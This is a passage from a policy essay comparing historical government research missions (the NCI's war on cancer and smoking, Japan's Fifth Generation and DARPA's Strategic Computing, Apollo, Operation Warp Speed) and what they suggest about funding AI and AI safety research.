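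The idea of a less hazardous cigarette also diverted attention from helping people quit. Carter's health adviser, Peter Bourne, said in 1977 that such a cigarette was the only feasible way to significantly reduce the harm from smoking, because education had failed. The same month, Philippe Shubik of the advisory board complained that the country was in the middle of a lung cancer epidemic and had done "absolutely nothing about it". He said hardly any hospitals ran clinics for people who wanted to quit, and far more people had applied to his own institution's clinic than it could take.

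### Tobacco as a model for AI safety research

This history supports the case for spending more on AI safety research. Preventing cancer was less glamorous than curing it, industry resisted prevention, and the mission's managers devoted less than 1% of their budget to smoking. Yet reduced smoking averted nearly three times as many deaths from the five cancers as better treatment did. If a mission to advance AI treats safety the same way, it may neglect the work that would do the most good.

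But research was only part of what reduced smoking. Surgeons had published evidence against cigarettes by 1939, a larger study followed in 1950, and the Surgeon General's report made the danger widely known in 1964, all before the Act. Afterwards the decline depended on warning labels, taxes, advertising bans and millions of people deciding to quit. The NCI's plan to halve the cancer death rate by 2000 depended partly on reducing smoking, but Kaluzny and O'Brien say the effort to carry out the plan was too small to have a major effect on smoking rates. The early research was still essential, since people had little reason to quit until they knew the danger, and it cost very little compared with the later search for cures.

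The total number of deaths averted doesn't show what an extra dollar would have done either. A field can have saved millions of lives and still have few good projects left to fund. In Canada, 61% of men smoked in 1965 and 10% in 2020, so a fall of that size cannot happen again. A funder needs to know how many more deaths the next dollar would avert, which depends on how much money the field already has and what is blocking progress.

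In 1977 a little more money for prevention might have saved many lives. Suppose the NCI had spent an extra 1% of its budget, $8 million a year, on helping people quit smoking over the next ten years, and that this had brought the whole decline in smoking forward by one month. Less smoking averted an average of 75,000 lung cancer deaths a year between 1975 and 2020, so bringing the decline forward by a month would have averted at least 6,000 more, at about $13,000 each. The queue for Shubik's clinic suggests that there was demand. But nobody knows whether the money would have had that effect, and the benefit would have come slowly, when few of the politicians who approved the spending were still in office to take the credit. The Cancer Letter reported that Arthur Upton, the NCI's director, told the President's budget office in 1977 that a cancer can take 20 to 40 years to develop after its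 first cause.

Tobacco is also an example chosen in hindsight. In 1977 the NCI was spending about $90 million on research into chemical and other physical causes of cancer. None of that work appears among the causes of averted deaths in the 2024 study, which counted no forms of prevention other than screening and reduced smoking. Someone who used the chemical research as the model for AI safety research would be much less optimistic.

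By 1971 scientists knew what caused most lung cancer, and the remaining obstacles to preventing it were mainly political and commercial. Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle for some of the harms people fear from advanced AI, because researchers don't yet know how those harms would arise or how to prevent them. That is a reason to fund research, but it also makes success harder to recognise, because there is no equivalent of the lung cancer death rate. Other harms from AI are already familiar, and for those, rules and enforcement may matter more than further research.

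AI companies also have more reason to make their products safer than cigarette companies did. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data, whereas cigarette companies lost a sale when a smoker quit for his health. Public money therefore does most for safety when it funds work that companies gain little from paying for themselves, such as measuring harm to people who aren't their customers or testing whether a safeguard works as advertised. The less hazardous cigarette did not work as advertised. The NCI had good measurements of the tar that a machine drew from a cigarette, but they didn't show how much tar smokers took in, because people smoked differently from the machine.

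## The computing race of the 1980s: Japan's Fifth Generation and the US reply

The computing race of the 1980s is the closest precedent for today's AI programmes. Unlike the War on Cancer, it was a contest between countries, and its goal was AI itself. In 1982 Japan launched a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States, Britain and the European Community responded with their own programmes. American politicians talked about Japan much as they now talk about China.

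### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had guided the growth of the country's steel, car and electronics industries. In computers, Japanese firms had mostly followed American and British designs. In 1979 MITI commissioned a three-year study of what kind of computer should come next, and in 1982 it started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. MITI and Japan's computer companies set up an institute in Tokyo to run the project. They planned three years of early research, four of building components and three of work on a prototype.

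Japan's Fifth Generation planners wanted a machine that could reason from a large store of knowledge. They measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is a single step of reasoning. A typical workstation performed about 100,000 per second, and they wanted between 100 million and 1 billion.

To get there, they bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can prove that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Logic programming seemed to suit parallel machines, whose many processors could try different rules at the same time. The planners hoped that a logic language would connect the new hardware to the AI software running on it.

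The programming language was the first weak point. In ordinary logic programming, a computer can go back and try another rule if the first leads nowhere. The project's language made each process commit to one suitable rule and discard the rest. That made the processors easier to coordinate, but a program could miss an answer that followed from its own rules, which removed much of the reason for using logic. The second weak point was the hardware. The planners expected single processors to stop getting much faster, but those processors kept improving. The institute built five parallel machines, and workstations with conventional chips soon outperformed them. MITI had committed to an approach before anyone knew whether it would work, as the NCI's planners had with cancer viruses.

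The project ended in the early 1990s as a commercial failure, though it trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists and advanced the theory of parallel logic languages. MITI's evaluation committee, which had an interest in justifying the project, credited it with major contributions to parallel software. The idea of parallel machines was partly just early. When single processors stopped getting much faster in the 2000s, chip makers turned to using many at once, and today's AI runs on highly parallel chips. But that AI uses neural networks, which learn from examples, instead of the logic programs MITI had backed.

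### The alarm in Washington

In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American reply, reports that many of Feigenbaum's colleagues called him "chicken little" but that Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and suggested the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded his work for years, as one body that could respond.

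In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista feared that Japan would do to computers what it had done to cars. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista urged him to spend much more.

Cooper didn't share the alarm. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had taken the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" and that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. These admissions come from interviews for a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, so Roland and Shiman had unusual access to the people involved without having to please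 the agency.

Kahn wanted the money because he thought that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left talented university researchers short of funds, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. But his first proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan. By the following May he was citing the Soviet Union instead, though the three main research areas had not changed.

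### MCC and Alvey

American companies were already organising. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called a meeting of industry leaders that led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Competing companies paid to join, chose which research to fund and worked on it together. The companies that funded a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years.

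MCC opened in 1983 with nineteen members, and over the next eight years companies put about $300 million into it. IBM and AT&T stayed out, apparently because the Justice Department had recently investigated them for breaking competition law. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research, so the race framing changed the law as well as budgets. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered with the government, but that number doesn't measure what they achieved.

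Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation went to Japan in October 1981 to discuss working together. The British government instead set up its own programme, Alvey, which ran from 1984 to 1990. Alvey supported research on knowledge-based software without committing Britain to a single technology, so its bet was broader than Japan's.

### How the American plan was meant to work

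DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), arranges the research in layers. Shared tools and networks are at the bottom, followed by chips, new computer designs, and AI abilities such as vision and speech, with military applications at the top.

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about which of these layers should drive progress. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and see what applications became possible. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the American West before crossing it. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for that. He insisted on a timetable with milestones and on three applications, one for each armed service, whose needs would "pull" the technology forward. According to Roland and Shiman, the final plan contained both ideas without reconciling them.

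Much of the AI was to come from expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as a set of if–then rules. Existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. DARPA estimated that its robot vehicle would need 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, just to navigate. The table gives the plan for each application and the outcomes that Roland and Shiman report.

| Application | What DARPA wanted | What it would need | Outcome |
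|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | A robot scout able to travel 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h | Vision computers running 10–100 billion instructions a second, when the best ran 30–40 million | DARPA cancelled it; university research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | A cockpit assistant that monitors the aircraft, advises on tactics and talks with the pilot | Expert systems about 100 times faster than existing ones | Some useful components, then cancellation |
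| Battle management (Navy) | Software to forecast enemy actions and compare possible responses | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second | Two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |

Congress approved the programme in December 1983. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and about $600 million over five years. Its accounts show a total of just over $1 billion by 1993. That total was more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades.

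Kahn believed the country had more computer scientists than it needed, but DARPA warned in the plan that people trained in AI and chip design were in short supply. If the warning was right, Romer's argument about scarce researchers applies, and some of the new money would have gone to higher salaries.

### Why the robot vehicle failed and the Navy's software worked

The vehicle's engineers had to start designing before the technology they needed existed. In August 1984, DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle. The university and company laboratories that were supposed to improve its vision received most of their contracts in 1985, and MIT received its contract three months after the vehicle's first public run.

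The timetable was also more demanding than the researchers had advised. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experts in computer vision what they could achieve by when, and raised their figures by about a fifth. They protested and he compromised, but they still thought the goals were too difficult.

On that first run, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h, slower than most people walk. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle, but it was still far from driving cross-country at 60 km/h. The vehicle's vision program gave different results from one day to the next. It mistook shadows and patches of new asphalt for the edge of the road, and was confused by the low autumn sun glittering on the surface. One of the vehicle's programs worked only on flat ground. At Carnegie Mellon University,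 where researchers were testing similar methods on a smaller vehicle, the computer sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads.

DARPA wanted demonstrations every few months and invited the press. In the two months before one demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests. They chose proven equipment and narrow solutions that would pass the next milestone, because a public failure would have been damaging. Researchers elsewhere were supposed to use the vehicle to test riskier ideas, but it was seldom available. Cooper had expected applications to advance the technology, but in this case the deadlines drew engineers away from that work.

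Carnegie Mellon's work lasted longer. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had paid for a separate test vehicle there to see what a university could do with much less money. The university's later NavLab vehicles were still running when Roland and Shiman finished their book.

The Navy's software had better conditions. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the commanders received. Officers tried each version and reported problems, and the programmers fixed them. This is close to the controlled trial and quick feedback that Nelson thinks drive progress. The Navy also set the requirements, whereas DARPA had largely guessed what the other services wanted. The task was easier too, because a planning program starts from reports that people have already put into words and numbers, while a robot has to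 work out what it is looking at.

### The critics of 1984

In December 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a critique of the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had grown out of an electronic discussion at a Xerox laboratory in California about the danger of nuclear war. They argued that AI programs, like other computer programs, may act wrongly in situations their designers did not foresee, so nobody should rely on them for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

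That objection challenged DARPA's main argument. DARPA's plan described a radar that tracked enemy aircraft automatically. When four planes approached together and then split up in four directions, the radar lost them all, and programmers at home needed several days to correct it. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed machines that could adapt to surprises. If Ornstein and his co-authors were right, AI would be least reliable in unexpected situations.

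Other members of the group asked who would write a robot tank's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise women and children in its path. They worried most about nuclear weapons. DARPA had written that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. President Reagan had announced his plan for such a defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a few months before the computing plan appeared. At a Senate hearing, Cooper dismissed as hypothetical the question of whether a president would have time to decide before an automatic system fired at a Soviet missile. Joe Biden, then a senator, told Cooper that he didn't want the missile programme in the hands of a man like him.

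The critique did not change the plan. Most computer scientists welcomed the new money, even those who doubted DARPA's promises. Military officers, like the critics, saw fighting robots in the plan, but they liked the idea. Roland and Shiman think the group's opposition made the programme more credible in the Pentagon. Public debate moved to Star Wars, where software was an obvious weakness. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of Jacky's writings from the time, lists his June 1985 article for *The Atlantic* on this weakness and a debate at MIT that year that the national press covered.

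The critics were wrong to suspect that DARPA's computing programme was a cover for Star Wars. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this, and Cooper privately thought that Star Wars would not work. The vehicle's trouble with shadows supported the critics' doubts about reliability. DARPA never produced the autonomous weapons they feared, but that was because the technology fell short, not because anyone had made it safe. The plan's budget covered applications, technology, infrastructure and programme support. Some testing would have come under these headings, but DARPA set nothing aside for studying how the systems might fail.

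Two insiders had a different objection, which was that AI might not be ready. Both sat on a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and dissented when the panel endorsed the military applications in 1984. Robert Everett had helped develop the computers for America's air defences, and Frederick Brooks had led the software work on IBM's main computer line in the 1960s. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve. He recommended working on powerful microcomputers, which companies were already improving for the market. His advice appeared deep in the report, after DARPA had started spending.

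### Cuts and a new goal

Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, the computer scientist who had rewritten the plan for publication, all left DARPA within months of each other in 1985. Congress then passed a law requiring automatic budget cuts to reduce the deficit. Reagan protected Star Wars, so the cuts fell harder on other defence research, including Strategic Computing. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, spent much of his two years trying to get the money back.

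Jack Schwartz took over in late 1987 and didn't believe anyone could coordinate a technology as complicated as machine intelligence. He compared the plan to a swimmer fighting the current and said DARPA should wait for a wave and ride it. He withdrew support from expert systems because they seemed unlikely to reach their goals. That was a sensible response to the evidence, but the military applications depended on those systems.

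DARPA moved the money towards parallel computers for scientific calculation. Stephen Squires, who managed this work, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. By the early 1990s DARPA described its aim as "high performance computing" and had stopped talking about machine intelligence, but it never announced that the first goal had failed. The General Accounting Office noticed the change in 1993, but Congress didn't ask for an explanation, whereas the cancer virus programme had to answer to the Zinder committee.

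### What the billion dollars bought

Speech recognition and programs that understand written English met or exceeded the targets set in 1983. DARPA also expanded MOSIS, a service that let university researchers and students design their own chips and have them made. MOSIS started before Strategic Computing, so only its growth can be credited to the programme.

The programme's best-known machine was the Connection Machine, which used thousands of simple processors. It showed that large parallel computers could do useful work, but they were very hard to program for most tasks. Its maker, Thinking Machines, failed as a hardware company, and Roland and Shiman report that some people blame DARPA's support for sheltering it from the market too long. Meanwhile, conventional chips had improved so much that one of Carnegie Mellon's later vehicles ran on a commercial laptop that the programme had not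 helped develop.

The most often cited by-product is DART, a program for planning military transport, which DARPA added after the original three applications. The armed forces used it during the 1991 Gulf War, and its supporters say it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without giving figures. Moving an army is expensive, so a better schedule could save a great deal, but how much DART saved depends on what the planners would have done without it.

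*Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of a history of DARPA's AI programme, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending heavily on AI. Bowen wonders what would have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks. Kahn had wanted networking in the programme, but the manager responsible kept it separate, and the National Science Foundation took over the lead. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, which had paid for the network that the internet grew out of, and the web was cheap to develop partly because governments had already funded what it ran on.

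Another review, *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The vehicle's record supports this, since its vision needed computers hundreds of times faster than the best of 1983. Roland and Shiman judge that DARPA probably used the money as well as any government research programme does, and better than most, but that the programme worked as a general fund for computer science. The coordinated push towards intelligent machines, which DARPA had given Congress as the reason for a special programme, failed.

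### Was the threat real?

Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, so American politicians found the warnings about AI easy to believe. But the Fifth Generation project cost only about ¥57 billion, or $320 million. IBM alone had spent nearly five times that on research in 1982, and the American reply cost about three times as much as the Japanese project. Japan also planned to make the results available to researchers everywhere, to show that it could contribute original research and not just copy other countries.

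America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the 1980s. This is weak evidence that Strategic Computing worked, because Japan's approach would probably have failed whatever the Americans did. It is better evidence that Cooper and Kahn were right about Japan in 1983, although they were telling Congress something different at the time.

The race framing mainly helped to raise money quickly. It may also have led DARPA to copy its rival. In May 1983 Kahn proposed that American logic machines should reach 100 million inferences a second by 1990, matching the lower end of Japan's target, even though he thought the Japanese project was heading the wrong way. Congress had little reason to question DARPA's promises about robot scouts while congressional staff were complaining that the agency wanted too little money.

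## Two missions that met their targets: Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

DARPA never got its robot scout, but two other American missions succeeded faster than most experts had thought possible. In December 1960 White House science advisers told President Eisenhower that a Moon landing would cost $26–38 billion on top of existing plans and could not happen until after 1975, according to a NASA history copied by The Black Vault. Astronauts landed in July 1969. When covid-19 began to spread in early 2020, the fastest vaccine ever developed, for mumps, had taken about four years. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed that May, and regulators authorised two covid vaccines in December.

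Apollo and Operation Warp Speed are the strongest cases for mission programmes. In both, people were tempted to skip safety checks to meet a deadline, and the two programmes handled that pressure differently.

### Apollo's goal and its money

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked NASA whether the country could beat the Soviets to the Moon, and said he wanted a space programme "in which we could win", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* On 25 May he proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade.

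Competition with the Soviet Union explains Apollo's budget. Eisenhower had reacted to his advisers' estimate by saying he "couldn't care less" whether anyone reached the Moon. Under Kennedy and Johnson, NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and NASA and its contractors employed about 411,000 people in 1965. Spending peaked three years before the first landing, early enough for engineers to tackle the hard problems first. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that NASA's current Moon programme will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo.

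Engineers in 1961 knew a good deal about how to reach the Moon. They still needed a design and a great deal of hardware, but they did not have to wait for a scientific discovery. NASA had adopted a landing as its long-range goal in 1959. *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a report by a NASA task group set up in May 1961, planned a first attempt for 1967. But engineers had not settled on a method, and a NASA history reports that Kennedy's announcement startled even Robert Gilruth, who led the agency's work on crewed spacecraft.

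Apollo's effect is unusually easy to see because no other programme has landed people on the Moon. Without the race, the landing would probably have come much later, if at all. The programme also ended, and NASA's 1973 budget proposal said that Apollo had achieved its objectives and needed no money for the following year.

### Did the Moon programme make the economy grow?

Politicians who want a new moonshot often say that Apollo paid for itself in new technology. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this on American manufacturing. The difficulty was that NASA hired firms that were already good at the work, and those firms might have grown anyway. The two economists got around this in three steps:

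1. They took declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which reflected what space flight required and not which American firms were strongest.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technical terms, and rated each industry in each county by how close its inventions were to space technology.
3. They compared growth before and after 1958 in places with high and low ratings, and checked whether the gap widened more in the industries NASA bought from than in other industries.

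Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft uses data on 86 urban counties and 19 industries from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958 the high- and low-rated places grew at similar rates, which makes the comparison more believable.

Firms in the favoured industries and counties grew by 35 to 50% in employment, capital and output. But their productivity did not rise, and the study found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The gains were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although new technology often takes decades to spread. Florida State University (2026) reports that each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 draft put these figures at $1.60 and $1.80, so the estimates depend heavily on the method. Both versions put the effect of NASA spending below that of ordinary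 government spending.

Kantor and Whalley counted only contractors and only manufacturing. NASA also paid universities and ran its own research centres, where spillovers were more likely, and the study leaves out any benefit to services or to other countries. The study is still strong evidence against the claim that a mission's by-products will repay its cost. In the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Whalley advised asking what completing the mission is worth. The value of completing Apollo was mostly Cold War prestige, which economists cannot easily price.

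### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside their spacecraft on the pad. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical spark, and burst the cabin within about 15 seconds. The hatch opened inwards, took at least 90 seconds to remove, and would not open against the pressure of the fire. All three men died from the fumes. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it, so the first firefighters arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm.

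American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA history, describes a 1964 review for the agency which warned that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen. The same year a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote that the danger was greatest on the launch pad. Even so, the cabin contained about 70 pounds of nylon netting, foam and Velcro.

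Investigators disagreed about how much the deadline was to blame for the fire. NASA's review board concluded that the Apollo team had focused on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed overconfidence after years of using pure oxygen without an accident. According to *Trial by Fire* (Mandel, 2019), flight director Gene Kranz told his staff three days after the fire that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and that nobody had stood up to stop the work.

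Kranz was not an investigator, but the record supports him. The spacecraft had left the factory with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and crews at the launch site had worked on it around the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. NASA's administrator, James Webb, later told the senators that the agency already had the knowledge behind some of the safety changes made after the fire, but could not have used it "without major change in the whole schedule". NASA had chosen the hazardous pure oxygen atmosphere for its simplicity and low weight, not because of the schedule, but the schedule made people less likely to stop and look for hazards.

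The committee defended the 1969 target as essential to managing the programme, but said safety must come first "even at the expense of target dates". Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster. They also worried that, without the fire, Congress might never have heard about the poor management at North American. NASA had documented the poor management in 1965 but did not tell the committee, which first got the document from an unofficial source.

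NASA then changed both the spacecraft and the way it managed risk:

- Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in five seconds.
- They ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials and replaced the nylon.
- They switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the ground.
- Managers classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and required emergency crews to train for fires.
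- A new flight safety office, independent of the people running the flights, reviewed designs and tests.
- Congress ordered NASA to appoint an outside safety panel.

The Apollo 1 fire delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months, but by NASA's 1967 estimate it added only $472 million, or 2%, to the cost of Apollo. The lunar lander and other parts of the programme were behind schedule and used the time to catch up. American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery* adds that a Soviet cosmonaut died in April 1967 when his parachute failed, so the Soviet programme had to stop as well. NASA still landed before the deadline and won the race, though people in a race tend to assume that a pause will lose it.

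### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A company normally tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on tens of thousands, and builds a factory only when it knows the vaccine works. Much of the waiting between these stages protects the company's money, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed moved that financial risk to the government, so the stages could overlap.

The programme supported six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. If each has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The candidates were not fully independent, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus. This shared target made it more important to vary the technology. The table lists the deals the government had announced by August 2020, worth about $11 billion in all.

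| Company | Technology | Government's commitment | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, due only if regulators authorised the vaccine | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | About $2.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus as carrier | About $1.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | Authorised February 2021, later restricted |
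| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus as carrier | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

If the government had backed only the two protein vaccines, which used the most established of the three technologies, Americans would have waited until 2022 for a vaccine. An agency that chooses one approach early, as Japan's planners did with logic programming, has no protection if that approach falls short.

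The companies also started manufacturing before their trials ended. At a 40% chance of success, the government should expect to waste 60 cents of every dollar it spends this way. That is too much waste for most research, but it is worth accepting to get a vaccine sooner when a disease is killing thousands of people a day. Warp Speed could also give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies, which displaced some other production. In December 2020 the maker of Tepezza, a drug for a serious eye disease, announced a shortage because its contractor had to make covid vaccines instead.

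### The trials under a deadline

The programme kept the final trials at full size. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, and each gave half of them a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill with covid, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). The autumn wave of infections shortened the companies' wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

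Political pressure peaked just before the presidential election of 3 November. Early in October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a rule requiring companies to monitor at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The rule made authorisation before the election practically impossible. President Trump called it a "political hit job", but the FDA kept it. Peter Marks, the agency's head of vaccine regulation, had already said he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before trials showed it was safe and effective. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson both paused their trials that autumn while doctors investigated an illness in a volunteer.

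Russia showed what a government might do without such a regulator. In August 2020 it approved a vaccine that researchers had tested on 76 people, and named it Sputnik V. A large trial later found that it worked well, but the government did not know that when it approved the vaccine.

Warp Speed differed from Apollo 1 mainly in who judged safety. NASA's own managers, who were also trying to meet the schedule, had decided that the launch rehearsal was not hazardous. Warp Speed's managers could pay for trials and factories but could not authorise a vaccine.

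Even a full-size trial can miss rare side effects. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 7,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly four people per million doses, and regulators recognised the problem in April 2021, after Americans had received nearly 7 million doses. The safety work therefore had to include monitoring after the launch as well as trials.

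### What earlier research had made ready

An mRNA vaccine instructs the body's cells to make one of a virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke a damaging immune reaction, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Government and university scientists had also learned from research on related viruses how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna, Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used this method of stabilising the spike.

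Some of the science behind Warp Speed's vaccines came from a mission that failed. In 1997 President Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years. The NIH set up a Vaccine Research Center to find one. There is still no AIDS vaccine, but the centre's scientists helped work out the structure of the coronavirus spike protein and designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine with the company.

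A 2023 study in the medical journal *BMJ* estimated that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on developing, making and buying mRNA covid vaccines by March 2022. Only $337 million of that, about 1%, was spent in the three decades or so before the pandemic, but the later spending could not have produced a vaccine in 2020 without it.

### What the programme achieved

Warp Speed missed one of its targets. In May 2020 the government said it aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, though officials later described the aim as having the first doses ready by then. Government auditors counted 63.7 million doses released by 31 January, about a fifth of the original number, and the total passed 300 million around the end of April. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million, because they had planned manufacturing far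 better than injections.

Estimates of the vaccines' benefits vary enormously. Researchers working with the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, calculated that the vaccines prevented 3.2 million American deaths and saved $1.15 trillion in medical costs in two years. A 2025 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford estimated that the vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by late 2024. The two teams made very different assumptions about how deadly the virus would have been to people without a vaccine.

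Neither figure measures the effect of Warp Speed, because some vaccines would have come without it. Pfizer took no US government money for development, its partner BioNTech had German funding, and Britain authorised their vaccine nine days before the United States did. The programme probably mattered most for Moderna, which had never sold a product and went on to supply about two-fifths of the doses Americans received in the first half of 2021.

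Operation Warp Speed had a budget of about $18 billion by October 2020. American agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so preventing about 1,800 deaths would have justified its budget. In January 2021 covid was killing about 3,000 Americans a day. This economic case is much stronger than any for Apollo, and it doesn't depend on spillovers.

### When a mission is likely to succeed

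Apollo and Warp Speed had four conditions in common, which the table compares with cancer in 1971 and AI today.

| Condition | Apollo | Warp Speed | Cancer in 1971 | AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target anyone can check | Yes | Yes | No, "conquest" had no definition | For single tasks, but not for "winning" |
| Knowledge largely in hand | Yes | Yes | No | For building stronger models, but much less for making them safe |
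| One main buyer | Yes | Yes | No, hospitals and patients chose treatments | No, companies and consumers buy most of it |
| A defined end | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Two successes alone prove little, since people remember the missions that worked. Failures help show which condition matters most. The search for an AIDS vaccine had a clear target, an obvious end point and governments ready to buy the result, but decades of funding have not produced a vaccine. DARPA's robot vehicle project had a target speed and distance and a single military customer, and it also failed. Both efforts lacked the necessary knowledge, which supports Nelson's argument that understanding has to come first.

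The other conditions affect what a government can expect for its money. When the government is the only buyer, as with Moon rockets, little would happen without its money. AI is different because companies are already spending heavily on it. Having a single buyer also does not ensure that people use the result, since by the summer of 2021 the United States had more covid vaccine than people willing to take it.

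AI's lack of an end point is a particular problem when AI development is framed as a race. Kennedy's race ended once astronauts had landed and come home, but there is no agreed point at which a country has won at AI, and so no natural moment to stop and check for danger. The Genesis Mission has many separate goals, and some may meet all four conditions even though its overall aim does not.

A government could also use Warp Speed's methods for a narrow AI safety problem, such as building a tool that detects a particular kind of tampering with a model. It could fund several competing designs, promise to buy any that passed a published test, and have an independent body run the test. This works only if someone can write the test in advance, and nobody can yet do that for many of the harms people fear from advanced AI.

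## Safety and ethics research inside two missions: nuclear reactors and the human genome

Operation Warp Speed could buy vaccines but couldn't approve them, whereas in 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, both to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. The nuclear programme's safety research lost money to a more exciting goal. The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the whole of human DNA, reserved a fixed share of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social problems. The ethics researchers kept this money but had little say in what the project did.

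### One agency to promote reactors and license them

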